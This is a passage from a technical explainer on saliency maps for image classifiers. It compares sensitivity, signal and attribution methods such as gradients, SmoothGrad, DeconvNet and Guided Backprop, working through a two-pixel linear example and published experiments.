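# Three families of saliency methods: sensitivity, signal and attribution

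## What a saliency map is, and the three questions it can answer

A saliency map is an array of numbers, one for each pixel or region of an image. A program computes it from a trained image classifier and a single input image. Drawn as a picture, the map should show how the classifier treats that image. Researchers have published dozens of methods for computing these maps. The methods differ in their arithmetic and, less visibly, in what their numbers measure.

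Most people who use the maps want to check a classifier. A network can score well on a test set by relying on something incidental in the photographs, and its accuracy won't show this. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, looked for such cases in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He computed a map for every image in the validation set, using the network VGG16. The class whose maps had the smallest share of their values inside the box marking the object was "basketball". In several images, the maps largely miss the ball, and the network labelled a basketball without any sports scenery as a ping-pong ball. Alber suspected that the network had learned the scene rather than the ball. His reasoning depends on the map's values measuring how much each region contributed to the output, but many saliency maps measure something else.

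### Class scores, ReLUs and the two passes

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns one number, called a class score or logit, for each possible class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Saliency methods usually start from the score and skip the softmax. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) does the same when generating images that a network scores highly for a class, since the probability of "dog" can go up merely because the scores of the other classes go down.

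Layers of neurons connect the image to the scores. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In most of the networks relevant here, that function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Computing the scores from the image, layer by layer, is called the forward pass. Training fixes the weights before anyone computes a saliency map.

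The backward pass starts from one class score and uses the chain rule to compute the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel at once. At a ReLU, the backward value passes through unchanged if the neuron's sum was positive in the forward pass. If the sum was negative, the value becomes zero, because a small change to the sum would not change the neuron's output. For example, if two neurons have sums 2 and −3 and receive backward values 0.4 and 0.7, they pass back 0.4 and 0.

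Many saliency methods run a backward pass with one rule changed, so they look more alike than they are. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, point out that only some of these altered passes divide the class score among the pixels, even though they all run through the same network in the same direction.

For any one image, each ReLU is either on or off. With those settings fixed, the network reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. This is one reason it makes sense to test saliency methods on a linear model.

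### Three questions about one image

Suppose a network gives a photograph a high score for "car". Someone might want to know how the score would change if the pixels changed a little, what pattern in the photograph activated the network, or how the score divides among the pixels, such as how much comes from the wheels and how much from the road.

*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) sorted the existing methods by these questions into three families, called function, signal and attribution. "Function" refers to the operation that the network applies to the image, which the gradient approximates near that image. Later that year, a companion paper on how such methods fail, *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017), renamed the first family "gradients (sensitivity)". "Sensitivity" is the better word because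 every family has something to do with the function. The companion paper also distinguishes attribution from the other families by completeness, the requirement that the values for all the pixels add up, at least approximately, to the output they explain.

Montavon et al. had also used a car to draw part of this distinction. They wrote that a sensitivity method answers "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not what makes it a car. A photograph of a car can have many pixels that would change the score if altered, but those are not necessarily the pixels that produced it.

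Terminology varies across the literature. Simonyan and his co-authors used "saliency map" specifically for the gradient map, and the taxonomy paper follows them, while the companion paper uses "saliency methods" for all three families. "Attribution" is used even more broadly. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* calls every method of this kind a pixel attribution method, including plain gradients.

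Other divisions are also in use. That chapter and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) both divide methods by computation, into perturbation-based and gradient-based. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort methods by their assumptions, such as the reference input and the rule for passing values back through a network, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Their scheme is finer and probably more useful for comparing two attribution methods. The older three-way division has the advantage of separating methods whose outputs are different kinds of quantity. It does not cover methods such as occlusion, which only mask or perturb the input and record the new score.

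### The two-pixel example

Kindermans and his co-authors argued that a method meant for networks with millions of parameters should give the right answer for a linear model. Their two-pixel test case goes back to an example about brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). In that example, one sensor picks up a brain signal and a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal.

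In the image version, the data are

x = y·(1, 0) + ε·(1, 1).

Here y is the quantity that the model should recover, a number between −1 and 1, and ε is a random number unrelated to y. The left pixel contains y + ε, and the right pixel contains only ε. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. Training it on such data leads to the weights w = (1, −1), because (y + ε) − ε = y for any ε.

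Four terms describe the pieces:

- The filter is the weight vector w = (1, −1), with which the model extracts its output from the data.
- The pattern is the direction in which the data vary when the output varies, here (1, 0).
- The signal is the pattern multiplied by the output, y·(1, 0), the part of this particular image that carries information about y.
- The distractor is the rest, ε·(1, 1). It carries no information about y, and the filter cancels it.

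When y = 1 and ε = 2, the signal is (1, 0), the distractor is (2, 2), and the image is their sum, (3, 2). The output is 1·3 − 1·2 = 1, the correct value of y.

The sensitivity is the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. For a linear model, that is the filter, here (1, −1). Raising the left pixel from 3 to 3.1 raises the output from 1 to 1.1, and raising the right pixel from 2 to 2.1 lowers it from 1 to 0.9. The two pixels are equally influential, and the sensitivity is the same for every image.

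The signal, (1, 0), instead shows what y contributed to the image, and y contributed nothing to the right pixel.

To compute the attribution, Kindermans et al. multiply the signal by the filter, pixel by pixel. This gives (1·1, −1·0) = (1, 0), so the left pixel receives the whole output.

The signal and the attribution are both (1, 0) only because of the numbers in this example. Suppose the camera records the same scene on a brightness scale with twice as many steps. The image becomes (6, 4), and the filter has to become (0.5, −0.5) to keep the output at 1. The sensitivity halves and the signal doubles to (2, 0), but the attribution is still (1, 0).

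### A correct sum does not settle the attribution

A more obvious way to divide the output is to multiply each weight by its input. The model computed 1·3 + (−1)·2, so the left pixel is credited with 3 and the right pixel with −2, which also sum to 1.

It differs from (1, 0), the attribution of the signal, because it includes the distractor. The distractor (2, 2) times the filter is (2, −2), and adding this to (1, 0) gives (3, −2). The distractor's contributions, 2 and −2, cancel in the total but remain in the map. If y stays at 1 but ε is −2, the image is (−1, −2), the output is again 1, and weight times input gives (−1, 2). The left pixel, the only one with any information about y, now appears to count against the output.

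We get a third candidate by assuming that the signal lies along the filter. The estimated signal is then (0.5, −0.5), and multiplying it by the filter gives an attribution of (0.5, 0.5). This also sums to 1, as does every pair of the form (1 + k, −k), so completeness rules out very little.

The attribution (3, −2) is not necessarily a mistake. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, a short forerunner of the taxonomy paper, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) accepted that weight times input is a valid decomposition of what a ReLU network computes, but objected that it treats the entire image as signal. The preferred attribution, (1, 0), also has a drawback. It gives the right pixel nothing, even though setting that pixel to zero would raise the output from 1 to 3, which someone debugging the model would want to know.

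The disagreement is over which image the division should be measured from. Weight times input measures from an all-zero image. If we measure from an image that contains only the distractor, (2, 2), the input differs by (1, 0), and multiplying that difference by the weights also gives (1, 0). An attribution needs a baseline because the result depends on this choice. The right answer for locating the evidence about y in the image is (1, 0), but getting it requires knowing the distractor, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

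### Why the filter follows the distractor

Simonyan and his co-authors introduced their gradient map with a linear model and considered it easy to see that the size of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. This is correct if importance means influence on the output, but not if it means evidence about y. In the two-pixel example, both weights have size 1, even though the right pixel contains no evidence about y.

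This happens because the filter has to meet two conditions. Its dot product with the pattern must be 1, so that the output has the right scale, and its dot product with the distractor's direction must be 0. If the distractor lies along (1, 1), only multiples of (1, −1) meet the second condition, so the distractor determines the line on which the filter lies. The pattern determines only the filter's length and which way it points along that line.

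If the distractor changes to (1, 2) and the pattern stays at (1, 0), the filter becomes (1, −0.5), so its direction changes even though the signal has not moved. If instead the distractor stays at (1, 1) and the signal moves entirely into the right pixel, making the pattern (0, 1), the filter flips sign from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). Simonyan et al. display the absolute value of the gradient, so their map would be (1, 1) whether the signal is in the left or right pixel.

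A pixel that carries no information can even receive the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes of measurements differ in their average on one channel but not on the other. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the uninformative one has a correlation of 0.04. Yet the best linear classifier puts twice as much weight on the uninformative channel, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the extra weight helps to cancel it. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. Statisticians call an input like the uninformative channel a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues imagined a surgeon who uses classifier weights to locate a brain function, and who might therefore cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

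We can't calculate the signal from the filter and its output alone. With w = (1, −1) and an output of 1, the signal could be (1, 0), but (2, 1), (0, −1) and the full image (3, 2) also give 1 when multiplied by the filter. We have to find the pattern from data by observing how the pixels vary with the output. Doing this for each neuron in a deep network requires a separate method.

All of this assumes a structured distractor, meaning one that affects several pixels in a coordinated way and overlaps with the pattern. If the distractor were (0, 1), at right angles to the pattern, the filter would be (1, 0), the same as the pattern. Noise that affects every pixel independently and equally doesn't separate the two either, because no choice of weights can cancel it, and the smallest filter that still gives the right scale points along the pattern. The gap between filter and signal in a real network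 therefore has to be measured. Kindermans and colleagues measured it in VGG16 and concluded that the network operates largely under the influence of structured distractors.

### Comparing like with like

The three answers come in different units, as the change of brightness scale showed. Sensitivity is measured in score per unit of pixel value, signal in pixel values, and attribution in score. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a map from one family is better than a map from another, and the taxonomy paper tells readers to compare methods only within the same family.

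The difference may not be visible in published pictures. The paper shows gradients and signals in the original color channels, and attributions as heat maps with one value per pixel. It stretches the gradients and signals to maximize contrast, which loses the absolute size of the values. Alber later drew two signal methods, DeconvNet and Guided Backprop, as heat maps too, because these methods fail to reproduce colors.

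*iNNvestigate neural networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2018) introduced a software toolbox that covers all three families. The toolbox's PyPI listing, also titled *iNNvestigate neural networks!*, groups its methods under function, signal and attribution. Half of the toolbox paper's ten authors had also written the taxonomy paper, so this grouping is hardly independent support for the scheme, but it is a convenient inventory, and the table draws on it. The table places each method by what it is meant to show, which may differ from what it does show. On a linear model, for example, DeconvNet and Guided Backprop return the filter rather than the signal.

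| Family | Question | Typical methods | Units of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (originally "function") | How would the class score change if the pixels changed slightly? | Gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image | Class score per unit of pixel value |
| Signal | Which pattern in the image activated the network? | DeconvNet, Guided Backprop, PatternNet | Pixel values |
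| Attribution | How does the class score, or its difference from a baseline score, divide among the pixels? | Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Deep Taylor decomposition, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, PatternAttribution | Class score |

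## Sensitivity: the gradient of the class score

In the two-pixel example, the sensitivity was the filter (1, −1) for every image. A deep network has no fixed filter, but near any one image it behaves like a linear model, and the gradient supplies that model's weights. Simonyan and colleagues used the approximation

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w·(x − x₀).

Here S is the class score, x₀ is the image under study, x is an image close to it, and w lists the derivatives of S with respect to each pixel value at x₀. For a ReLU network, the formula is exact as long as the change from x₀ to x doesn't switch any neuron on or off.

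### From derivatives to a picture

Researchers used gradients as explanations before applying them to large image networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) took the gradient of a class's probability at one input. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing that feature raises or lowers the probability, and the size shows how strongly. They tried this on measurements of 150 iris flowers, with a classifier that separates the species *Iris versicolor* from two others. The gradients showed that smaller petals distinguish one of the other species from *versicolor* and larger petals distinguish the other. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would have marked petal size as important without showing that its effect has the opposite sign for the two species.

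A color image has three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan et al. took the absolute value of each and kept the largest, so a pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets the value 0.5. They also averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

Taking absolute values discards the sign of the derivative, and the sign is sometimes useful. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov et al., 2017) kept it for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, so a positive derivative counts toward the class. In photographs the sign depends on the surroundings. A ball has positive derivatives if it is white on a dark background and negative ones if it is dark on a bright background. Smilkov et al. therefore preferred absolute values for photographs. They also capped each map at its 99th percentile, because a few pixels have such large derivatives that the rest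 of the picture would otherwise look almost black.

### More or less a cat

As with Montavon et al.'s car, a bright pixel in the gradient map for "cat" shows that changing the pixel would change the cat score, not that the pixel produced it. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. They argue that a sensitivity map would highlight the flowers, which are not evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels could uncover more of the bird. The example is somewhat generous to the gradient, which describes only the effect of tiny changes, but it clearly illustrates the difference between what would change a score and what produced it. They also found large gradient values in the empty sky of a volcano photograph.

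Simonyan et al. expected the most influential pixels to coincide with the object. They tested this by using gradient maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. They had trained their network without any boxes, so the result shows that the maps contain information about location. But the maps tended to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, so they needed a separate color-based segmentation step to find the rest.

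### Why the maps look noisy

A typical gradient map of a photograph shows a rough trace of the object among scattered bright pixels. Smilkov et al. suggested that these pixels appear because the derivatives fluctuate under changes to the image that are too small to see. The gradient stays constant until a ReLU switches on or off, and then it jumps, although the score changes continuously. A large network has so many ReLUs that an invisible change to the image can switch several of them.

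Suppose an image has a single pixel, and the class score rises with slope 11 as the pixel's value goes from 0.50 to 0.51, falls with slope −9 from 0.51 to 0.52, and repeats this zigzag up to 0.60. The gradient is 11 at 0.505 and −9 at 0.515. Over the whole range the score rises by only 0.1, so neither gradient is close to the average slope of 1.

Smilkov et al. looked for such fluctuations in a real network. They recorded the derivatives for one pixel along a straight line from a photograph to a noisy copy that a person can't tell from the original. The derivatives changed substantially, even though the network classified every image on the line correctly. The fluctuations do occur, then, but data from one pixel isn't enough to determine how much of the noise they cause.

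Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed a different cause, that networks let irrelevant features through their ReLUs. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a patch of random pixel values. The patch had no bearing on the class, but the trained network's gradient maps were nonzero there. Kim et al. called such maps untruthful. That is fair if the maps are supposed to show evidence for the class, but they are correct as measures of sensitivity, because training had not reduced the score's dependence on the patch to zero.

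In a second experiment on 100 images, they switched off internal activations in either the object or the background. Switching off the object's activations lowered the correct class's score much more, although the network seemed to pass object and background features forward about equally often. Their remedy, RectGrad, blocks values below a threshold during the backward pass, so its output is no longer a gradient.

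### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass alone and averages many gradients:

1. Add random Gaussian noise to every pixel value of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score at the noisy image.
3. Repeat this n times with fresh noise and average the gradients.

As a formula,

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εᵢ),

where M is the ordinary gradient map and each εᵢ is noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov et al. recommended a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, which is about 25 to 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of n, so going from 50 samples to 200 only halves it. These settings have lasted: *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* used 10% noise and 50 samples in 2025.

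In the zigzag example, averaging the gradient over noise wide enough to cover many teeth gives a value close to 1, the overall slope. This works only if we keep the signs when we average. If we take absolute values first, we average 11 and 9 and get 10.

The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies SmoothGrad as post-processing that removes noise. But averaging also changes what the gradient measures. The average of the gradients over all possible noise equals the gradient of the average score, so with enough samples SmoothGrad gives the exact sensitivity of a blurred version of the network. This sensitivity is how the average score of many noisy copies would respond if the original image changed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly describes the result as less local than the plain gradient.

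Whether SmoothGrad's smoothing is an improvement depends on the use. Someone who wants to know which regions generally matter will probably prefer the smoothed map, but someone studying how tiny changes can make the network misclassify an image needs the fluctuations, because they are part of how the network responds. Smilkov et al. acknowledged that the noise might faithfully describe the network. They judged SmoothGrad by eye on 200 random images and found its maps more coherent than plain gradients.

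The noisy copies must also be valid inputs. Adding noise to a nearly white pixel can push it above the maximum pixel value, where the network's behavior is irrelevant. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples and puts their share as high as 12.6%.

### Class score or probability

Baehrens et al. differentiated the probability of a class, and Simonyan et al. differentiated its score. These can give very different maps. Take a classifier with two classes and two pixels, a and b, whose scores are

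S(cat) = 2a + b and S(dog) = 2a − b.

The gradient of the cat score is (2, 1), so the score is twice as sensitive to pixel a as to pixel b. But raising a raises both class scores equally, so the probabilities don't change. With two classes, the gradient of the cat probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the cat score minus that of the other score. At p = 0.9 this is 0.09 × (0, 2) = (0, 0.18), so the sensitivity to pixel a is zero.

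Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turned this into a general objection to score gradients. Adding the same function g of the image to every class score multiplies each exponential in the softmax, and their sum, by exp(g), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every image, but each gradient map changes by the gradient of g, so we can choose g to give the classifier any cat map we like. In the example, adding −2a to both scores turns the cat map into (0, 1), and adding 50a turns it into (52, 1).

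This is also possible in a full-sized network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of the image classifier VGG19, tested with Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps using gradients at a late layer. The alteration moved the maps computed from class scores to the upper left corner of the image but did not change those computed from probabilities.

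Nobody adds such a function to an ordinary network on purpose, but the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why score gradients look like objects at all. They answered that a class score can also act as the logarithm of a density, which measures how typical the image is of that class. The score gradient then shows how to make the image more typical, which would explain why it follows the object's shape. If this is right, the map partly reflects what the network has learned about the data. They advised against using score gradients to explain classifications.

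Switching to probabilities removes the shared function, but it also scales the gradient by p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the network is nearly certain. At p = 0.999 the factor is about 0.001, so the whole map fades. Probability-based gradients can also be tampered with. Srinivas and Fleuret considered adding a small, rapid wave, ε·sin(mx), to the training loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by 10.

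Taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores avoids both the shared function and the fading. For cat against dog, this gives (0, 2) regardless of g or the network's confidence. But the user has to choose the rival class, and the map explains only that comparison.

### Do large gradients mark the features a model uses?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind most uses of gradient maps, that pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. They trained a network and ranked the pixels of every image by gradient size. Then they made one data set that kept only the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 10%, and another that kept the same number from the bottom, setting all other pixels to zero. They trained a fresh network on each data set and subtracted the accuracy of the bottom-pixel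 network from that of the top-pixel network. A positive difference supports the assumption, and a random ranking would give a difference of zero on average.

For small fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers, the pixels with the largest gradients were better for recognizing the class than those with the smallest. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the gradient ranking was mostly no better than a random one. For ResNets, a standard family of deep image networks, the pixels with the smallest gradients were better on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever the data sets kept less than 40% of the pixels.

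This is strong evidence against treating gradient size as a measure of useful information, but weaker evidence about the original network, because a new network may learn from features that the first one ignored. Because they lacked a ground truth, Shah et al. built a data set that has one, BlockMNIST. Each image contains a block with a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and a block with a fixed square pattern, placed one above the other in random order. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy on these images, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions. Their gradient maps still highlighted both blocks.

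When Shah et al. always put the digit at the top, the gradients in the pattern block largely disappeared. They concluded that the map for one image also shows where informative features appear in other images, and called this feature leakage.

They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Suppose the input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, and its sign gives the class. The other nine are zero. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin and whose gradient has the same size at each of the first five positions and is zero at the last five. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved this way too. Their maps correctly left out the last five positions but didn't show which of the first five held the signal.

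Leakage is a failure only if the map is supposed to show what produced the prediction. A network that has to recognize a digit in either block should respond if strokes of a 1 begin to appear in the patterned block. Its gradient there is a reasonable indication of which changes would make the image more like a 1 or less like one.

### Why adversarial training gives cleaner maps

Adversarial training makes a network resist small changes designed to fool it. At each step, it searches for the change to a training image that raises the loss most, within a size limit called the budget, then trains the network on the altered image. Shah et al. found that networks trained this way did much better on both of the paper's tests. Large gradients tended to mark the more informative pixels, and the BlockMNIST maps highlighted only the digit.

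The maps also become sparse, meaning that a few pixels have large values and most are close to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to a hidden penalty on the gradient. In a linear model, for example, if an attacker may change every pixel by at most ε, the worst attack moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. This reduces the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training the model to resist the attack means keeping that sum small.

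A penalty on the sum of absolute weights favors sparse solutions. Suppose a linear model must output 2 for the pattern (2, 1). The weights (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0) both work. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of squares, which is 0.8 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so it favors the first. The sum of absolute weights is 1.2 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can lower the first model's output by 0.12 but the second's by only 0.1. Adversarial training therefore favors the second pair, which gives one pixel zero weight.

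Lunk et al. proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the data and the network grow, and the attack budget and weight decay shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that minimizes, among all optimal classifiers, a combination of the gradient's average absolute size and a measure of complexity. The proof doesn't cover ordinary deep networks, and it uses a close variant of standard adversarial training, but their measurements suggest that the effect is more general. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger budgets gave smaller and sparser gradients. On CIFAR-10, even a small budget made the maps sparser with almost no loss of accuracy.

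They also tried attacks that limit the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares) instead of the change to each pixel. The theory predicts no preference for sparse gradients in this case, and one standard measure of sparsity did not increase. But Shah et al.'s clean BlockMNIST maps came from networks trained against this same kind of attack. The penalty therefore explains why maps become sparse, but probably doesn't fully explain why the remaining bright pixels fall on the object.

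### A better method or a different model

Adversarial training changes the model, whereas SmoothGrad changes only what the map measures, so the cleaner maps from adversarial training describe a network that behaves differently. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measures some of the differences between ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The table shows the results for plain gradients. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal values and approaches 1 if a few pixels dominate. Output instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the class scores.

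| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial with blur | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial with blur | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
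| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial with blur | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and, in a separate test, steadier when the input was noisy. It also increased their output instability, meaning that they changed more for a given change in the scores. Blurring reversed most of this increase on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary networks had the lowest output instability on all three data sets. Accuracy fell substantially, by nearly 30 percentage points on ImageNette with blurring.

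Bhusal et al. then showed maps from the first two data sets to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which network produced each map. When the students compared the maps side by side, 58% found those from the blurred networks easiest to understand, and 15% chose those from the ordinary networks. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each map made them trust the classification. The averages were 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. The students placed more trust in networks that were about ten points less accurate. The adversarially trained networks resisted attacks far better, which could justify some of that trust, but the students could not see this in the maps.

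A clean map from one network can even help predict which pixels another network needs. Srinivas and Fleuret trained a standard ResNet on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes, and trained other versions with different penalties on their gradients. They used each version's gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured the standard network's accuracy. The standard network stayed more accurate when the pixels were chosen using the gradients of either of two penalized networks than when they were chosen using its own. Those two networks' maps could not have reflected the standard network's particular weights. They were probably better at locating the object, whose pixels any competent classifier needs. Someone looking for a quirk of the standard network, such as reliance on a watermark, would still have to examine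 its own noisier gradients.

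## Signal: DeconvNet, Guided Backprop and what their pictures show

Signal methods are meant to show what in the image activated the network, whereas the gradient shows what would change a class score. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to trace the activity of individual neurons inside a network back to the pixels and show "what input pattern originally caused a given activation". Kindermans and colleagues later used this description to define the signal family. In the two-pixel example, a successful method would take the image (3, 2) and return the signal (1, 0).

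Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet and its successor, Guided Backprop, produce much sharper pictures than the gradient. They often show the outlines of an animal or a face where the gradient shows scattered dots. Most of this sharpness comes from copying parts of the input image, and the copy is nearly the same for every class.

### DeconvNet

To visualize a neuron, Zeiler and Fergus run an image through the network, keep that neuron's activation and set all the others in its layer to zero. They then send the remaining value down toward the pixels. At each layer, this takes up to three steps:

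1. Unpooling reverses max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small block of its input. During the forward pass, a record called a switch stores the position of that value. On the way back, the value returns to the recorded position, and the rest of the block gets zeros.
2. Rectification sets negative values to zero.
3. Filtering sends each value back through the filter that it came from.

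Zeiler and Fergus describe DeconvNet's filtering step as flipping the filter. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to every patch of its input. For a row of three pixels (a, b, c) and the filter (1, 2), the outputs are a + 2b and b + 2c. If the backward values at these outputs are r and s, DeconvNet multiplies the filter by each value and adds the result to the patch that produced that output. The pixels then receive r, 2r + s and 2s. The middle pixel combines r and s with the weights 2 and 1, which is the filter in reverse order.

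Simonyan and colleagues compared DeconvNet's steps with the chain rule and found that filtering and unpooling match it exactly, so DeconvNet differs from the gradient only at the ReLUs. There, the gradient sets a backward value to zero if the neuron was off in the forward pass, whereas DeconvNet does so if the backward value is negative. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.

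To choose images, Zeiler and Fergus searched the ImageNet validation set for the nine strongest activations of each feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces. For one feature map in the fifth layer, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the DeconvNet pictures all showed grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve a network. In an earlier design, pictures of the second layer contained artifacts because the first layer's filters moved four pixels at a time. They halved this step and shrank the filters from 11 to 7 pixels across, which removed the artifacts and improved classification.

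As a check, they slid a gray square over three images. When the square covered the region shown in the picture, activity in the feature map fell sharply. In one image, however, the strongest feature responded to the lettering on a car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. So even a perfect picture of what activates a strong feature doesn't explain the class score.

### Guided Backprop

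Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues developed Guided Backprop for networks without max-pooling. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), they built image classifiers that shrink feature maps with ordinary convolutions instead, so there were no switches to record. DeconvNet still gave clear patterns for the first three layers, but it produced no recognizable structure for higher ones. They argued that a neuron in a higher layer responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent it and the backward pass has to get information from a particular image.

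The on and off states of the ReLUs can supply that information. Guided Backprop therefore applies both rules, passing a backward value only if the neuron was on in the forward pass and the value is positive. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to block negative values because those values belong to neurons that lower the activation under study.

They then replaced the shrinking steps in their trained network with max-pooling to compare the methods with and without switches. Guided Backprop worked equally well either way, while DeconvNet failed completely without switches. Guided Backprop also gave cleaner pictures in a network that had used max-pooling from the start. Here, a method "worked" if its pictures looked sharp and recognizable. Neither this comparison nor Zeiler and Fergus's pictures tested whether the map for one class differs from the map for another.

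### The three ReLU rules on one example

Suppose four neurons have the sums 2, −1, 3 and −2 in the forward pass, and the backward values −1, 4, 2 and −3 arrive from the layer above. The three rules pass on different values:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Incoming backward value | −1 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Gradient passes | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
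| DeconvNet passes | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Guided Backprop passes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Neuron 1 is on, and raising its output would lower the class score. The gradient includes this effect, but DeconvNet and Guided Backprop discard it. Neuron 2 is off, but DeconvNet passes back a 4, the largest value in the table.

The extra step in DeconvNet and Guided Backprop, called a backward ReLU, stops positive and negative backward values from canceling. In the gradient, many such values reach each pixel and largely cancel, but they add up when every layer has a backward ReLU. The final map can still contain negative values, because the last step multiplies by a filter and filters contain negative weights.

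The result is no longer a derivative of the class score. Springenberg et al. acknowledged this and called the result an "imputed" version of the gradient.

### The filter again

A linear model has no ReLUs, so DeconvNet and Guided Backprop both return the gradient, as Kindermans and colleagues pointed out. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is the filter (1, −1), not the signal.

In a deep network, DeconvNet and Guided Backprop combine the filters of many neurons as if each filter pointed in the direction of the signal its neuron detects. This is correct only if there are no structured distractors for the filters to cancel. When there are, a sharp combined picture isn't evidence that the individual directions are right.

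We can also build the same linear function out of two ReLUs:

max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁) = x₁ − x₂.

For the image (3, 2), Guided Backprop still returns (1, −1). For the image (1, 2), where y is −1 and ε is 2, the first neuron is off. The second neuron is on but receives a backward value of −1, which the backward ReLU blocks. The map is (0, 0), although the output depends on both pixels just as before. Guided Backprop can therefore give different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

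### Why a random network returns the image

The linear model doesn't explain why the pictures look so good. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) studied a network with one layer of convolutional filters, followed by ReLUs and a layer that computes the class scores. All its weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Such a network has learned nothing, so a map that explains its scores should look like noise. They proved that with many filters, Guided Backprop approximately returns the input image, whichever class score it starts from.

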